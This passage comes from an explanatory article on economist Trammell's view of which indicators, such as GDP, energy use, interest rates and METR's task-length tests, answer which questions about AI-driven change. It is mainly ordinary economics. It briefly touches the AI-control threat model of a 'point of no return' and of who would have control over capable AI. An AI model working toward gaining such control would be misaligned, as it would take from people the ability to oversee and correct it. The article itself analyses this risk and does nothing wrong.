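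The VSL could also have risen for reasons unrelated to how good life is. Trammell suggests that people may have stopped believing in heaven, or may have come to see jobs such as coal mining as more dangerous. He treats the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in well-being. The direction of his finding is plausible, given how many useful goods have appeared since 1940, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

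### Which indicator fits which question

Trammell doesn't expect any single number to replace GDP. He tentatively accepts GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world will seem to be changing, provided that people divide their attention roughly as they divide their spending.

No economic series can be used to answer Kokotajlo's question about the point of no return, but direct tests of AI systems come closer. Trammell praises the research group METR for tracking how long a task AI can complete, because progress on that measure would eventually lead to full automation of at least some kinds of work. Such tests can measure what a system can do, but not whether anyone will give it power.

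| Forecasting question | Best indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the economy in a recession or an ordinary boom? | Real GDP | Early estimates change |
| How fast will officially measured output grow? | Real GDP | Methods may change before the forecast ends |
| Can the economy make far more of nearly everything? | GDP growth at both old and new prices | New goods can hide a jump |
| How fast will life seem to change? | Real GDP growth | Attention may not follow spending |
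| How large is the AI industry? | AI's share of spending, with AI GDP in current dollars | Falling prices hide growth in quantity |
| How close is a product to needing no human work? | Capital's share along its supply chain | High profits look like automation |
| How fast could machines multiply? | Doubling time of industrial capacity | No fully automated industry exists to measure |
| How fast is civilisation using physical resources? | Energy consumption | Misses gains in efficiency |
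| Do investors expect a boom? | Long-term real interest rates | Debt and fear also raise them |
| How much better off are people over several decades? | Trammell and Jones's measure | Very sensitive to the interest rate |
| Could people soon lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI? | Tests of what AI systems can do | Ability doesn't show who will have control |
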